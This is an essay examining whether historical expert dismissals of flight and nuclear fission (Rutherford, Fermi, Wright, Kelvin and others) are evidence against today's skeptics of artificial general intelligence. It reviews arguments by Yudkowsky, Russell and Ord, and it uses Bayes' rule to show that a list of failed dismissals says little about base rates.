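# Do past mistaken dismissals of technology count against today's AI skeptics?

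## What is the argument from past dismissals, and who makes it?

The argument from past dismissals is about how far to trust experts who doubt a new technology, and it starts from a few famous cases. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a British audience that anyone who looked to atoms for a source of power was talking moonshine. Nine years later a reactor ran in Chicago. In 1901, by his own later account, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. For about a dozen years, writers who worry about artificial intelligence have cited these cases against people who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) is impossible, or too distant to be a concern yet.

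A mistaken dismissal here means an expert's claim that a technology is impossible, impractical or far off, made shortly before it arrives. Nobody disputes that experts have made such claims, though historians may question individual stories. People disagree about what those mistakes imply. Some who cite Rutherford mean only that a great physicist can be wrong, which is close to trivial. Others mean that today's doubters probably are wrong, which is a much bolder claim. It is often hard to tell from the citation alone which one a writer means.

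### The exchange of 2016

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review with a headline denying that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He was criticizing *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and in particular the surveys of researchers that Bostrom cites there. Etzioni had run his own survey, asking the elected fellows of the main scientific society for AI when they expected superintelligence. Eighty of them, or 41 percent, replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose "never". Etzioni considered anything past 25 years beyond the foreseeable horizon, so by his reckoning 92.5 percent of the answers supported not worrying.

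The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni, unlike Bostrom, had not asked anybody about a threat. More than half of the highly cited researchers who answered Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Russell had filled in Etzioni's survey himself and ticked "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could have used his survey figures to write that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

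Dafoe and Russell bring up Rutherford late in their argument. They cite Chernobyl as a warning against claiming that a powerful technology carries no risk, and Rutherford as a warning against claiming that it will never arrive. They write that the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after Rutherford's moonshine speech, and they conclude that it is "better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it".

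Only the quarter of respondents who answered "never" had said anything much like what Rutherford said, so the comparison can count only against them. The people who answered "more than 25 years" included Russell, who plainly did not think his own answer foolish. Etzioni was not in the "never" camp either. He told Inverse, an online magazine, that malevolent AI is reasonable to think about over fifty or a hundred years, but not urgent. The moonshine story therefore carries less weight here than its fame suggests. The stronger argument in the reply, which doesn't depend on Rutherford, is that a catastrophe more than 25 years away can still deserve attention now, as with climate change.

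Etzioni's conciliatory response, dated 2 November 2016, did not mention Rutherford. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, and left the remaining disagreements to be settled over time.

### Four claims from the same examples

People cite the flight and fission stories to support at least four different claims, and an objection that refutes one may not affect the others.

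1. The possibility version: an expert's dismissal does not prove a technology impossible or distant.
2. The uninformative-expert version: experts say "far off" about equally often whether a technology is near or far, so the statement carries little information.
3. The skeptics-are-wrong version: because past dismissals failed, today's AI skeptics are probably mistaken.
4. The precautionary version: dismissals are too unreliable to justify leaving a grave danger unprepared for.

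One sound case is enough to support the possibility version of the argument. If Rutherford was wrong once, eminence doesn't guarantee being right. Though this sounds obvious, even one counterexample is useful against the unspoken belief that experts are almost certainly right. *Failures in technology forecasting*, an essay replying to two of the argument's best-known users, concedes that many people may start from that belief.

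The uninformative-expert version of the argument is a claim about a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A dog that barks all day never misses a visitor, but its barking isn't evidence that someone is at the door, as it would be if the dog were otherwise quiet. Similarly, an expert who always says a technology is "decades away" may well be right most of the time, but you can't learn from him when things have changed. To show that experts are like this, one has to know what they said both when a technology was near and when it was far off, and a list of mistaken dismissals covers only the times when it was near.

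To argue that today's skeptics are wrong, one needs a base rate, which is how often something happens in a whole class of cases. Here it is the share of all dismissals that proved wrong. The count should include correct dismissals of machines that never worked, although few people remember those. The base rate also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases to which one compares the new one. Doubts about AI could be grouped with physicists' remarks on energy and flight, with every prediction of failure by anyone holding an important title, or only with the forecasts of AI researchers. These classes could give very different rates, and one can't tell from the Rutherford story which to use.

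The precautionary version also depends on the stakes. A person can believe that experts are usually right and still think that isn't good enough when an error would be catastrophic. This reasoning can hold even if mistaken dismissals are too rare to suggest that today's skeptics are wrong, though whether it succeeds for AI depends on more than track records.

### Yudkowsky: the statement sounds the same either way

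The fullest statement of the argument is the 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues against waiting until AGI is clearly close before starting work on making it safe. His title comes from a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm helps because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm, only signs that people can keep disputing until it arrives.

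Yudkowsky cites history to support this. He claims that five years before key developments arrive, they very often still seem decades away to the public, to scientists outside the inner circle, and often to the inner circle as well. His examples are Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Enrico Fermi, who was skeptical of a uranium chain reaction in 1939 and produced one three years later.

Yudkowsky argues that when researchers say "fifty years", they are usually just thinking "I don't see how to do it", and that this thought feels the same whether the event is fifty years away or two. His point is "not that whenever somebody says 'fifty years' the thing always happens in two years". People also said that flight was decades away when it was, and someone who says today that AGI is fifty years off might be right as well. But people use the same words in both situations, so a listener cannot tell from the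 words which situation he is in.

One reader of the essay illustrated this with a twenty-sided die. If you roll it until a 1 comes up, you should expect to need twenty more rolls, and you should still expect twenty more immediately before the 1 appears. The example is helpful because it shows that the argument doesn't have to accuse experts of bad reasoning. Their "far off" can be sensible and still be useless as a signal. But research accumulates, while each roll of a die is independent of the last, so one would have to check whether experts become any less dismissive as a technology approaches.

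Yudkowsky gives two further reasons to expect that people often won't see a breakthrough coming. The first is that breakthroughs depend on the best knowledge in a field, while most people judging the matter have average knowledge. In the last few months before his reactor ran, Fermi could see how to build it, but a physicist outside the project might still have said it was fifty years away when it was already running in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The second is that researchers tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have. Splitting atoms was laborious in 1933, and Yudkowsky suspects Rutherford thought that people who talked of atomic power did not know how hard his job was. He sees a similar attitude in AI researchers who tell the public how much effort current systems take. When he asked a panel of prominent researchers to name feats they were sure AI could not manage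 within two years, they went quiet.

Yudkowsky's essay is a nearly pure example of the uninformative-expert version. Its advice to start safety work without waiting for agreement leans towards precaution, but its historical claim is that experts' words reveal little about how near a technology is. Yudkowsky also accepts that the ignorance is general, and guesses that the best forecasters of the past said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" all along. His evidence is the weak part of the argument. He gives a few vivid cases of people saying "far off" when the event was near, but mostly relies on the reader to agree that they had been saying it for a long time before.

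Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to Fermi in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, in the book's online companion, tells how the physicist Isidor Rabi brought Szilard's idea of a chain reaction to Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" Pressed, Fermi said he meant a remote possibility, and pressed again, he said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it. One lesson the companion draws, familiar from 2017, is that even a great expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change. Another is that someone can occasionally see that such a change is possible before everyone else does, as Szilard did, though that is different from seeing when it will happen. The companion rejects a third lesson, that every remote possibility is worth worrying about if it could kill us. Without that limit, the precautionary version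 of the argument would apply to any imaginable disaster.

### Russell and Ord: prepare anyway

Russell was using the Rutherford story by November 2014, when he replied to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014). He wrote that the time between an authority calling something "impossible" and the insight that proves the authority wrong may be hours, rather than the centuries Brooks had suggested. He immediately added that none of this proves AI will be the end of the world.

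Russell tells the story at greater length in his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. Szilard reads a report of Rutherford's speech in The Times over breakfast, goes for a walk, and invents the chain reaction on the way. Russell concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, particularly when our future is at stake". The last clause makes this the precautionary version of the argument. Russell compares AI researchers who deny that their field can reach its goals to a bus driver who is heading for a cliff and assures the passengers that the fuel will run out first. Such a driver would be reckless even if he were right about the fuel.

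Within about a page of the Rutherford story, Russell, himself a leading expert, says that success in AI is not certain and that he thinks it "quite unlikely" within the next few years, but that it seems prudent to prepare. This is consistent if his argument is precautionary, since he wants preparation whatever the date. But if the story is read strictly, as showing that expert forecasts are uninformative, then his "quite unlikely" would be no more informative than anyone else's.

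Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the precautionary version its most careful wording in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. In the passage that *Failures in technology forecasting* takes as its starting point, Ord writes that confident denouncements by eminent scientists give us reason to be skeptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives ...", since their "track record just isn't good enough for that". This conflicts with the uninformative-expert version, because a dismissal that gives us reason to be skeptical carries some information, even if too little to bet our lives on. Ord then concedes, in lines excerpted on Goodreads' *The Precipice Quotes*, that there are plenty of examples on the other side.

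Yudkowsky, Russell and Ord, who share the same worry, also draw on the same set of four cases, as *Failures in technology forecasting* points out. This is probably because they read one another or a common source. A reader who finds the Rutherford example in a magazine, an essay and two books has still seen only one piece of evidence.

### The popular form

None of these writers says that AI skeptics are probably wrong because Rutherford was, but others come very close. In his ironically titled newsletter post *AI will fail*, Ruben Hassid lists more than forty failed dismissals, from Socrates on writing to a video-rental executive on Netflix, with the later success under each. The list includes Rutherford, as well as the physicist Lord Kelvin, who dismissed flying machines. Hassid then gives five recent remarks about AI, including one by the linguist Noam Chomsky and one by the economist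 Daron Acemoglu, and concludes that history does not repeat itself "but the people betting against it do". Hassid sells AI workshops to companies and offers them at the end of the post.

This list is poor evidence. It contains no dismissal that turned out right, so it cannot show how often dismissals are wrong. It also mixes different kinds of judgement. Microsoft's chief executive was attacking a rival when he called Linux a cancer, and the record company that turned down the Beatles was making a judgement of taste. Neither was estimating whether something could be built. Acemoglu's remark that AI's productivity gains are likely to be minimal is about economics, and a person could accept it while expecting very capable machines. Still, most people have probably met the argument in this form, and it is persuasive simply because the list is so long.

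The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke expressed this attitude in his First Law, which he proposed in a 1962 essay. He wrote that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong". This is the version of the argument that says skeptics are usually wrong, and it asserts a base rate without a count of cases to support it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* opens with the law and applies it in Russell's favor. Russell is a distinguished scientist, though only 58, and he says superintelligent AI is possible, so by Clarke's law we should listen to him. The reviewer, Scott Alexander, says he is only half joking. Taken literally, the law also wouldn't count against most AI skeptics, because it is about claims that something is impossible, and most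 of them say "not soon" or "not dangerous".

### Doubting that it will come, doubting that it will harm

Capability skeptics doubt that AI will soon, or ever, match or exceed human abilities in every area, while risk skeptics doubt that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. A person can hold either view without holding the other.

Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from his book, gives examples of skepticism about both capability and timing. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, doubts capability on philosophical grounds. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A report from AI100, a long-running study of the field, stated that superhuman robots are probably not possible. Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher, was talking about timing when he compared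 worry about AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni's position is closer to Ng's than to Kelly's. According to a reader's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he later published a list of what he would take as signs that AGI was approaching, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors.

The risk skeptics in the article make different arguments, which don't depend on AI staying weak. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, says machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusts the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with any serious danger.

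Russell chooses his examples to suit the opponent. He answers the AI100 report by repeating the line about betting on human ingenuity. He answers Ng by imagining an asteroid due to strike in 2069 and asking whether anyone would wait until 2068 to start on a solution. He answers Pinker by citing Chernobyl and Fukushima, where the safety culture failed long after the technology had arrived. Rutherford's mistake would not have helped him against Pinker, because it was about whether the technology would arrive at all.

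In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Ord put the chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century at about 50 percent. If it does, he gave an 80 percent chance that we stay in charge of our future. Multiplying the 50 percent by the remaining 20 percent gives his overall figure of 10 percent for losing that control. A capability skeptic thinks the 50 percent is too high, and a risk skeptic thinks the 20 percent is too high. Rutherford and Wilbur Wright were wrong about whether and when something could be built, so their mistakes bear on the 50 percent. Applying them to the 20 percent takes a separate argument.

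## What did the experts on flight and fission actually say?

A dismissal can deny that any method will ever work, that a known method will work, or that success will come soon. The technology's arrival disproves the first kind of denial, but not necessarily the second. The famous quotations are usually too short to show which kind the speaker meant. In *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), the researcher Michael Aird reviewed the most popular cases and judged them less clear than Ord and Yudkowsky had implied. The older records mostly support his conclusion, though not always for his reasons. They also contain a few better examples that people rarely quote.

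### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford made his "moonshine" remark on 11 September 1933 at the British Association's meeting in Leicester, where he could count on the press to spread his views. In the usual quotation, given by Today in Science History, he says that anyone who expects power from the transformation of "these atoms" is talking moonshine, which sounds like a verdict on atomic energy in general. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how people received the discovery, quote a narrower version, in which he is speaking of using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In the London Times report, reprinted in the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he said that experimenters could not expect to gain energy "in this way". Two days after the speech, New Zealand's Otago Daily Times left out these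 limits, reporting in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) that experiments had proved the hope of releasing atomic energy to be moonshine.

"This way" meant firing protons at atoms. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with a proton beam in Rutherford's laboratory. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but according to figures Rutherford gave in a 1936 lecture, only one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters put in roughly six million times the energy they got out. Rutherford was right about this, and no power station works that way today.

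Atomic power came from a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and the fragments release more neutrons, which split more nuclei, so experimenters don't have to supply each projectile. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence of this splitting, called fission, in December 1938, a year after Rutherford died. According to Badash and colleagues, even the optimists had been hoping to improve known processes, because no physicist believed that an atom could break into large pieces. When Niels Bohr heard the explanation, he struck his forehead and said they had all been fools.

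This doesn't clear Rutherford completely. His colleague James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932, and *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's report of the Leicester talk, describes the neutron as a coming "powerful weapon of research" shortly before the moonshine remark. In that report, the remark covers atomic transmutation without any limit to protons. The surviving wordings don't show whether Rutherford meant it that broadly, in which case he was wrong within nine years, or meant only protons, in which case he was correct.

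His other statements suggest that he usually meant the narrow one. In 1914 he said that controlling the release of atomic energy did not "at present" seem promising. In 1932, when a reporter asked about commercial uses, he answered "We cannot claim that yet", according to the newspaper article *Lord Rutherford's Work*. In January 1936 he told an audience that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to make them in quantity using little energy. So he became somewhat less dismissive as the technology approached, which counts a little against the version of the argument in which expert opinion is uninformative.

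By contrast, Bohr told the Royal Danish Academy in the same month that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". He was speaking of practical nuclear energy in general, less than three years before the discovery of fission and seven before the first reactor. His mistake was both worse and clearer than Rutherford's.

### Did the dismissal defeat itself?

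Ord concedes in a footnote that Rutherford's pessimism irritated Szilard and provoked him to look for a way around it. Aird thinks this weakens the case. If the dismissal prompted the discovery, then the discovery was not about to happen anyway, and Rutherford was less astonishingly wrong than Ord's phrase "the very next morning" suggests. A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting* replied that the backfire helps Ord and Yudkowsky, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to set off such an important discovery, which shows how unpredictable technology is. The commenter added that if dismissals regularly had this effect, experts would be most wrong about the dangers they ruled out most firmly.

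The commenter is right about unpredictability, but both sides overstate what Szilard's idea did. Badash and colleagues write that the speech bothered Szilard, who took Rutherford a scheme for a chain reaction using alpha particles and protons. Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit anything and, by Szilard's account, threw him out of the office. The historians think this rebuff may have turned Szilard towards neutrons, an idea that came to him later on a walk in London. That sequence is hard to fit into a single morning, and Ord acknowledges in a footnote that the timing is disputed.

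Szilard also lacked an element that would work. He filed his first patents in 1934, but neither beryllium nor indium worked, and in the last days of 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the chain-reaction patent. At about the same time, Hahn and Strassmann found barium while trying to identify what neutrons produced from uranium. Once the news reached New York, both Szilard and John Dunning of Columbia University saw what it meant. Dunning wrote in his notebook that a self-perpetuating neutron reaction had been one of his main hopes since 1932–35.

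Rutherford's remark therefore did not do much to bring about the reactor. "The very next morning" refers to when the idea came, and building a reactor took nine more years and a discovery that nobody had predicted.

Rutherford may also not have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin, whom *Advent calendar #23* quotes, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and that his later denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a dreadful weapon. Some of the record fits this. In 1916 Rutherford publicly hoped that nobody would release the energy until mankind had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he approached Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, to suggest that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence.

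But Rutherford had been expressing doubts since 1914, long before the neutron was discovered. He also told a friend privately that if atoms could be set off, it would have happened long ago, and that he slept soundly. In 1936 he recommended slow neutrons to an audience, which he would hardly have done if he were concealing their importance. Jenkin's thesis is possible but seems unlikely. Ord thinks the lesson would hold even if Jenkin were right, because the public statements of leading authorities would still be untrustworthy. Aird replies that the case would then be a reason to distrust experts mainly when they might have a motive to conceal something, which is a narrower lesson.

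### Fermi's ten percent

Fermi made his "remote possibility" remark in private, and the wording comes from Szilard's later account. Yudkowsky's 2013 essay *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* quotes it from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission releases neutrons, and that if it does, "perhaps" someone could make a chain reaction. Badash and colleagues date the conversation to about 1 February 1939, a week after Fermi's colleagues at Columbia had confirmed fission. In their account, Szilard had come to propose that physicists keep their results secret, and Fermi thought a chain reaction too unlikely to justify such a break with open science. His "Nuts!" may have been a response to that proposal as much as to the physics.

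By March, experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons, Szilard and Edward Teller had persuaded Fermi to reconsider his doubt, and Fermi was explaining the work to naval and army officers. Robert Oppenheimer changed his mind even faster. He gave a colleague a supposed proof that fission was impossible, saw the evidence of fission a few hours later, and was soon talking about bombs.

Aird points out that an event with a ten percent chance should happen one time in ten, so one such event can't show that Fermi was a bad forecaster. Judging that would require many of his forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out. A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting* disagreed, arguing that a forecast that creates the wrong impression is in practice about as bad as a wrong forecast. If experts who privately believe ten percent say "remote" in public, a listener still can't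 tell whether the technology is close. The commenter also argued that the exact number doesn't matter, because Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, which shows how little of the necessary information he had.

Both replies are reasonable, and they help the possibility version of the argument. They also change the accusation against Fermi. "Remote" was misleading, but a listener can correct that by asking for a number, as Rabi did on the spot. And an expert who gives ten percent is saying he isn't sure, while people who list Fermi with Rutherford usually mean that he was.

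Yudkowsky changed his mind on the separate question of whether ten percent was too low. In the 2013 essay he wrote that he knew of no physical reason to think a chain reaction improbable. In his view, it was the default projection from what physicists already knew, and ruling it out would have required some new fact about nature. He suspected that Fermi was pretending to be more doubtful than he was, and would have said one percent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply.

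Readers then persuaded Yudkowsky that he might have been unfair to Fermi. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, a follow-up from the same year, he accepted that every route to the bomb may have depended on uranium-235, a rare form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Without a significant amount of it on Earth, there might have been no nuclear weapons, so Fermi's pessimism may have been justifiable even though it was wrong. Yudkowsky asked his readers for other cases in which even a smarter scientist couldn't have foreseen the error. He could think of only one, Kelvin's careful estimate of the sun's age, which was too low because nobody yet knew the relevant physics. Readers suggested continental drift, among others.

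The uranium-235 point probably wasn't Fermi's reason for saying ten percent, though it makes the figure look sensible in hindsight. Bohr had suggested only that February that this was the form slow neutrons split, and Fermi's figure was about whether neutrons would come out at all. The views of other physicists at the time provide a better defence. Otto Frisch, who had worked out the explanation of fission with Lise Meitner, at first concluded that a chain reaction was impossible because uranium deposits existed. He was wrong, because ore in the ground is nothing like the pile of purified graphite and uranium that Fermi eventually built. But he was arguing from evidence, so a physicist could sincerely doubt the chain reaction in early 1939.

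Yudkowsky also writes that Fermi said, two years before the reactor ran, that nuclear energy was fifty years off. That would be a far worse error than the ten percent estimate. But Yudkowsky is working from memory and gives no source, so the claim shouldn't count until somebody finds one.

### How surprised were the outsiders?

Yudkowsky claims more broadly that most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird objects that the bomb was a secret wartime project, so it may be weak evidence about technologies developed in the open. He adds that the British, Germans and Soviets had their own programmes.

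In 1939 the New York Times printed a claim that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could wipe out New York City, and Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate layman that year could have known that atomic bombs were conceivable. People were wrong about the date, as most nuclear physicists thought that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation.

When war broke out in September 1939, Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, believed that a bomb could not be made. The following spring, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that it would take a few kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. Bohr had also answered "no" in April 1939, because he thought a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. His estimate of the effort wasn't far off, since the Manhattan Project cost two billion dollars, but he didn't expect any country to undertake it.

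### Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright's 1901 prediction that man would not fly for fifty years is even harder to use than Fermi's remark. The only evidence that he made it is his own account, given in Paris on 5 November 1908 when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. The brothers flew for 59 seconds on 17 December 1903, and by October 1905, as American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* reports, they had a machine that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. Taken literally, the prediction was off by 48 years, but Wilbur made it only to his brother Orville, in private, so nobody else could have relied on it.

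Aird offers three other explanations. Wright may have made the story up because it made his achievement look more impressive, he may have misremembered it as a better story after seven years, or he may have made the remark in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. A commenter fairly objected that all this is speculation and that everything Aird had checked was accurate.

However, some evidence suggests that Wright didn't mean the speech to be taken strictly. In the version on the quotation site Great Aviation Quotes, he went on to say that his failure as a prophet had shocked him so much that he had "ever since refrained from all prediction". But in January of the same year, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to a fellow aviation pioneer, he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently, and boasted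 that this prediction had outlasted everyone else's. The beginning of the anecdote may still be true even though its ending isn't, but it reads like a good story for a banquet and is weak evidence.

The letter is arguably the better example of a Wright forecast, since he wrote it down at the time. It may also have been too pessimistic. On 13 January 1908 Henri Farman flew a circuit of more than a kilometre in France, though this was far short of what the Wrights had done in 1905.

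### Kelvin, Newcomb and the New York Times

The public dismissals of flight ought to be easier to check. Ord calls the list of eminent scientists who thought flight impossible or decades away "so well rehearsed as to be cliché" but gives no examples. Yudkowsky linked to a list without sources. Aird looked up its first and last quotations and could substantiate only the first.

Lord Kelvin's best-known line is that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* dates it to 1895. In *The Wright Flyer*, a message-board user called Mr. Miskatonic looked for the origin of such lines and found that only one of Kelvin's remarks on flight came with a source, an 1896 letter to Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who experimented with man-carrying kites. Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation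 other than ballooning", and that he expected no good results from the trials then under way.

The letter is milder than the slogan. Kelvin expressed a lack of faith in every method of flight except balloons, which is weaker than calling them impossible, and he was declining to join an enthusiast's cause rather than publishing a finding. The Wrights still proved him wrong seven years later. Kelvin was a great physicist but had no particular experience of flying machines, while Baden-Powell, who had some, was optimistic.

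Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer, went further than Kelvin. In the usual quotation, from the early 1900s, he argues that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances. Like Rutherford, he limited his claim to what people already knew. That limit excuses Newcomb less than Rutherford, because the Wrights flew with wood, cloth and a petrol engine and needed no new phenomenon of nature. If the quotation is accurate, Newcomb was wrong even about what known materials and forces could do.

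The New York Times was the furthest off, but its prediction hardly counts as a mistaken dismissal by the definition required for this argument. A 1903 editorial said mathematicians and mechanics would need "from one million to 10 million years" to produce a machine that would really fly, and the Wrights did it before the year ended. But the range looks like mockery rather than an estimate, and the anonymous writer was no expert on flight.

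### Which cases survive

None of the three cases that writers on AI use most is a clear example of an expert publicly denying that something could be done and then seeing it done. Rutherford comes closest, but he was right about the method he was discussing and wrong only on the broadest reading of his words. Fermi gave a defensible probability and dropped his doubts when the evidence came in. The evidence for Wright's forecast is his own anecdote.

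The clear errors are Kelvin's letter; Newcomb's argument about flight, on the usual wording; and two statements about fission that seldom appear on the lists, Bohr's in 1936 on practical nuclear energy and Tizard's in 1939 on the bomb. These show that first-rate scientists sometimes rule out what is only a few years away. But all four are easy to pick out because they turned out to be wrong, so Aird's complaint about biased sampling applies to Bohr and Tizard as well.

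## How much should a list of failed dismissals change a probability?

Even if every quotation on the usual lists were as plain a mistake as Bohr's in 1936, it would be unclear how far to discount the next dismissal, because the lists bear on AGI only indirectly. When an expert says a technology isn't coming, that is evidence about the technology, and its strength depends on how well experts can distinguish technologies that are coming from those that aren't. A list of failed dismissals is evidence about the experts, so it may change how much weight their word deserves, but it adds nothing else about the technology. People who make the popular form of the argument treat the quotations as direct evidence about the technology.

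### What one dismissal says about a technology

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A 10 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. To take account of a dismissal, you multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio:

> new odds = old odds × (share of coming technologies that experts dismiss ÷ share of other technologies that experts dismiss)

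Suppose you give a technology a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, and you hear an expert dismiss it. If experts dismiss 80 percent of the technologies that will arrive in that time and 90 percent of those that won't, the likelihood ratio is 80/90, or about 0.89, so your probability falls from 10 percent to 9.0 percent. These experts behave much like the people Yudkowsky describes, who say "far off" whether or not the technology is about to arrive, and you would lose little by ignoring them.

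Now suppose experts dismiss only 30 percent of the technologies that will arrive and 90 percent of those that won't. The ratio of these rates is one third, so the odds become 1 to 27 and the probability falls to 3.6 percent. All these percentages are illustrative, and measuring actual error rates is a separate, harder problem.

It helps to redo the sum with whole numbers. Imagine 1,000 proposed technologies, of which 100 will arrive.

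| | Experts who dismiss 80% of what is coming | Experts who dismiss 30% of what is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving technologies they dismiss | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other technologies they dismiss | 810 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Share of their dismissals that fail | 80 of 890 (9.0%) | 30 of 840 (3.6%) |
| Chance of arrival when they don't dismiss | 20 of 110 (18%) | 70 of 160 (44%) |

The experts in the middle column dismissed 80 percent of breakthroughs, but only 9 percent of the ideas they dismissed became breakthroughs. Even if a writer found all eighty failed dismissals and verified every quotation, a new dismissal from the same experts would still have about a ten in eleven chance of being right.

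People often confuse these two frequencies, and not only when they argue about technology. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender (2004) illustrate the mistake with a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them is ill. A positive result therefore means about a 2 percent chance of disease, though many people's first guess is nearer 95 percent. Psychologists call this mistake neglecting the base rate, and Magnus and Callender cite a 1978 study that found it common among physicians. People make the same mistake when they learn that experts scoffed at most great inventions and conclude that most things experts scoff at are great inventions.

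If a technology starts with a 10 percent chance of arriving, an expert's dismissal would make its arrival more likely than not only if the likelihood ratio exceeded 9. Experts would have to be more than nine times as likely to dismiss a technology that is coming as one that isn't. Even if they dismissed every technology that is coming, they would have to dismiss fewer than one in nine of the others. Their dismissals would then be one of the best signs of success an investor could find. Taken literally, Clarke's First Law describes elderly and distinguished experts this way.

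The only mechanism anyone in this debate has offered for a ratio above 1 is provocation, as when Rutherford's remark irritated Szilard. In an aside that Aird quotes, Yudkowsky says that Demis Hassabis was in the room when the panel of researchers declined to name feats beyond AI's reach, and that they knew he might have his company, DeepMind, do whatever they named. Aird accepts that this could make some forecasts backfire, but he expects random inaccuracy and a weak tendency towards accuracy to outweigh this effect. That seems right, since most dismissals don't provoke anyone capable of refuting them.

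You can also think a skeptic is probably wrong because the technology already looked likely to succeed. If your initial estimate is 60 percent, a dismissal from the less discerning experts lowers it to 57 percent, and one from the more discerning experts lowers it to 33 percent. At 57 percent you should still think the skeptic is probably wrong, but your reason is whatever led you to the initial estimate.

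The number of experts matters too. If ten of the less discerning experts dismissed the technology independently, you would multiply the odds by 0.89 ten times, and the probability would fall from 10 percent to 3.3 percent, slightly lower than after one dismissal from a discerning expert. Real experts read the same papers and share the same hunches, so ten of their dismissals are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Their agreement can still be informative even if each dismissal is almost uninformative alone.

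### What a list says about the experts

It is sensible to judge informants by their record. Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, treats people who draw conclusions as instruments, with reliability as a central virtue, and compares testing an informant to testing a gauge. But a list of failed dismissals includes only the skeptics' errors, so it can't show how reliable they were, just as we couldn't test a gauge using only readings saved because they were wrong.

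Aird states this objection precisely in a footnote to his review of the flight and fission stories. He compares two hypotheses, that experts' technology forecasts are right 99 percent of the time and that they are right 1 percent of the time. A reader of Ord or Yudkowsky has learned that people looking for examples of blunders found four. Those people would almost certainly have found four under either hypothesis, so the discovery barely favors one over the other.

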